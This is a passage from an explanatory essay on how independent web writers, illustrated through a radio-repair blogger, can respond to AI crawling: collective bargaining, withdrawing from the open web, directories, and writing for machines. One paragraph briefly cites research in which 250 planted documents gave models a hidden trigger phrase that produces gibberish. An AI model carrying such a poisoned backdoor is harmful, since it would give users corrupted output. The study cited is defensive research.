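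*Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) considers what rules would keep people producing good work. It rejects free use of everything, because writers would lose readers and get nothing in return. It also rejects giving each writer strong property rights to sell individually. In its model, an AI company with few rivals can pay less than it would take to encourage the best work. The shortfall is greatest for the most original creators, because the company prefers data that represents what many people produce. The paper calls this the "originality penalty".

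They also predict that, in the longer term, better models will lead more people to write with AI, which will make their work more alike and worsen the models trained on it. This could happen even if the AI company keeps buying new writing from people.

Dai and colleagues propose an intermediary that bargains for all creators and pays each according to how much the work adds to the total value. The RSL Collective is a step towards such a body. Dai and colleagues assume that the intermediary knows what each work contributes and acts faithfully for its members, and they do not present the proposal as a finished policy. Measuring what a post on radio hum adds to a language model would be very difficult. The result might also disappoint Ruth, because Luo and colleagues find that payment by contribution can be too low to keep creators whose data adds little.

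### Withdrawing from the open web

Some writers keep strangers and crawlers out by publishing only by email, behind a paywall or in a private group. Their readers don't arrive through a search engine, so generated pages and AI summaries can't divert them. A password blocks crawlers, but they can still read the text if a member copies it somewhere public.

Yancey Strickler, a co-founder of the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, described this retreat in his 2019 essay *The Dark Forest Theory of the Internet*. He took the image from a novel by Liu Cixin in which the universe seems empty because every civilisation hides from possible predators. Strickler argued that people were similarly leaving the public internet for newsletters, podcasts and private chats, where they could talk without advertisers, trolls or pressure to perform. His essay predates ChatGPT by more than three years, so generated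 text can't have started the retreat.

In *The Expanding Dark Forest and Generative AI* (2023), the designer Maggie Appleton argued that language models would drive more people out of public spaces online. As generated text filled those spaces, she reasoned, readers would doubt whether any stranger was human. Writers would have to prove that they were, for instance by using new slang, drawing on first-hand experience or meeting readers in person. Some of these are easier than others. Ruth can show first-hand experience by photographing her own workbench, but few of her readers will ever visit her. Models can imitate new slang once enough people use it in public.

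Strickler also warned that the public internet remains powerful after thoughtful people withdraw from it, and that those who stay decide what everyone else sees there.

Ruth's post gets 600 human requests a month, 480 of them from Google. If she sends the advice only to her 200 email subscribers, strangers like Anders won't find it and will have no way of knowing what they missed. Ruth won't know either, because her statistics don't count people who would have visited.

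The loss eventually shrinks her subscriber list too. Suppose one in 100 visitors from Google joins the list, and 2% of the list leaves each month. The open post brings in about 4.8 subscribers a month, enough to sustain a list of 240 (4.8 / 0.02). If she closes the post and nobody else joins, her list of 200 shrinks to 157 after a year and 97 after three. Withdrawal is therefore safest for a writer whose subscribers recommend the work to their friends, and riskier for a beginner, who has no audience yet.

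A site owner can compromise by keeping some posts public and sending others only to subscribers. The public posts bring in new readers but can still be crawled and summarized. Ruth might sensibly publish her repair guides and keep her more personal essays for people she knows, although the guides are easier for a summary to replace.

Directories kept by hand let a site stay public while depending less on search. Phil Gyford's ooh.directory, which opened in 2022, lists blogs by subject, and the search company Kagi keeps a list of personal sites and shows visitors their recent posts. People choose the entries and can exclude generated sites, so other sites are crowded out less than they are in search. But checking 10,000 sites once, at five minutes each, would take more than 800 hours. Directories also suit people who enjoy browsing better than people with a specific problem, such as a broken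 radio, who will probably still ask Google or a chatbot.

### Writing for machines

The last response is to welcome machines as readers. Tyler Cowen, an economist who has blogged since 2003, says he now writes partly for AI models. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, argues that people can influence what future models will be like by publishing, because developers train models to predict text people have written. For a writer who accepts this argument, *u* in the discouragement formula is negative, because machine use is a reason to publish.

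Their case can be set out in four premises.

1. Models learn from public pages or read them when answering questions.
2. What a model reads changes what it tells people.
3. Models reach people who would never have found the page.
4. This influence is worth having even if the writer gets nothing else from it.

The first premise is true of many open pages, and the third is plausible. According to Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, AI Overviews has more than 2.5 billion monthly users. A summary that draws on Ruth's post may help someone who would never have scrolled down to her link.

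The second premise is stronger when a model fetches a page to answer a question. If Anders asks ChatGPT about hum and it opens Ruth's post, it can put her capacitor values directly in its answer. Struyf is happy to share his software knowledge this way.

Influence through training is much harder to establish. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion tokens. If Ruth has written 60 posts totalling 80,000 tokens, they would make up about one part in 190 million of a collection that size. Her opinions on politics or economics would be lost among millions of others.

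That fraction understates her influence on questions that few people write about. If only five pages explain the fault in her radio, hers is a fifth of the material. Even then, a model may not retain much of it. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal et al., 2023) found that models answered factual questions less accurately when few training documents covered the fact. However, Souly and colleagues (2025) showed that 250 planted documents could make models of several sizes produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared. A few hundred pages can therefore matter when nothing else in the training data competes with them. But the planted documents all repeated one unusual pattern, so they are weak evidence that essays could change a model's answers.

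Cowen and Gwern are also unusual because many other people quote and discuss them, which gives a model far more material about their ideas than their own pages contain. Cowen has a professor's salary and a large human readership as well. A beginner has none of these advantages and no practical way to check whether a post has changed a model.

The fourth premise depends on what the writer wants. A model doesn't write back to correct a component value or become a friend, so Karlsson, who uses posts to find fascinating people, would lose much of what he writes for. Training also brings the writer no income without a paid licence. Chatbots and summaries can give credit by linking to their sources, and the CMA now requires Google to give it in the UK. But a model answering from its training usually can't identify the source of a particular idea, and influence alone gives little reason for satisfaction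 to somebody like Fenollosa, who resents the absence of his name.

Gwern is right that blocking and withdrawing have a drawback. If careful writers keep their work away from crawlers and careless ones don't, future models will learn more from the careless ones. This is a reasonable concern because reputable news sites block crawlers more often than misinformation sites do, although AI companies can filter their training data and buy licences. One person's decision will barely affect the mix of training data, because so many other people contribute to it.

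A new site on Cloudflare may be blocking AI crawlers by default, so writers who want models to learn from their work should check their settings.
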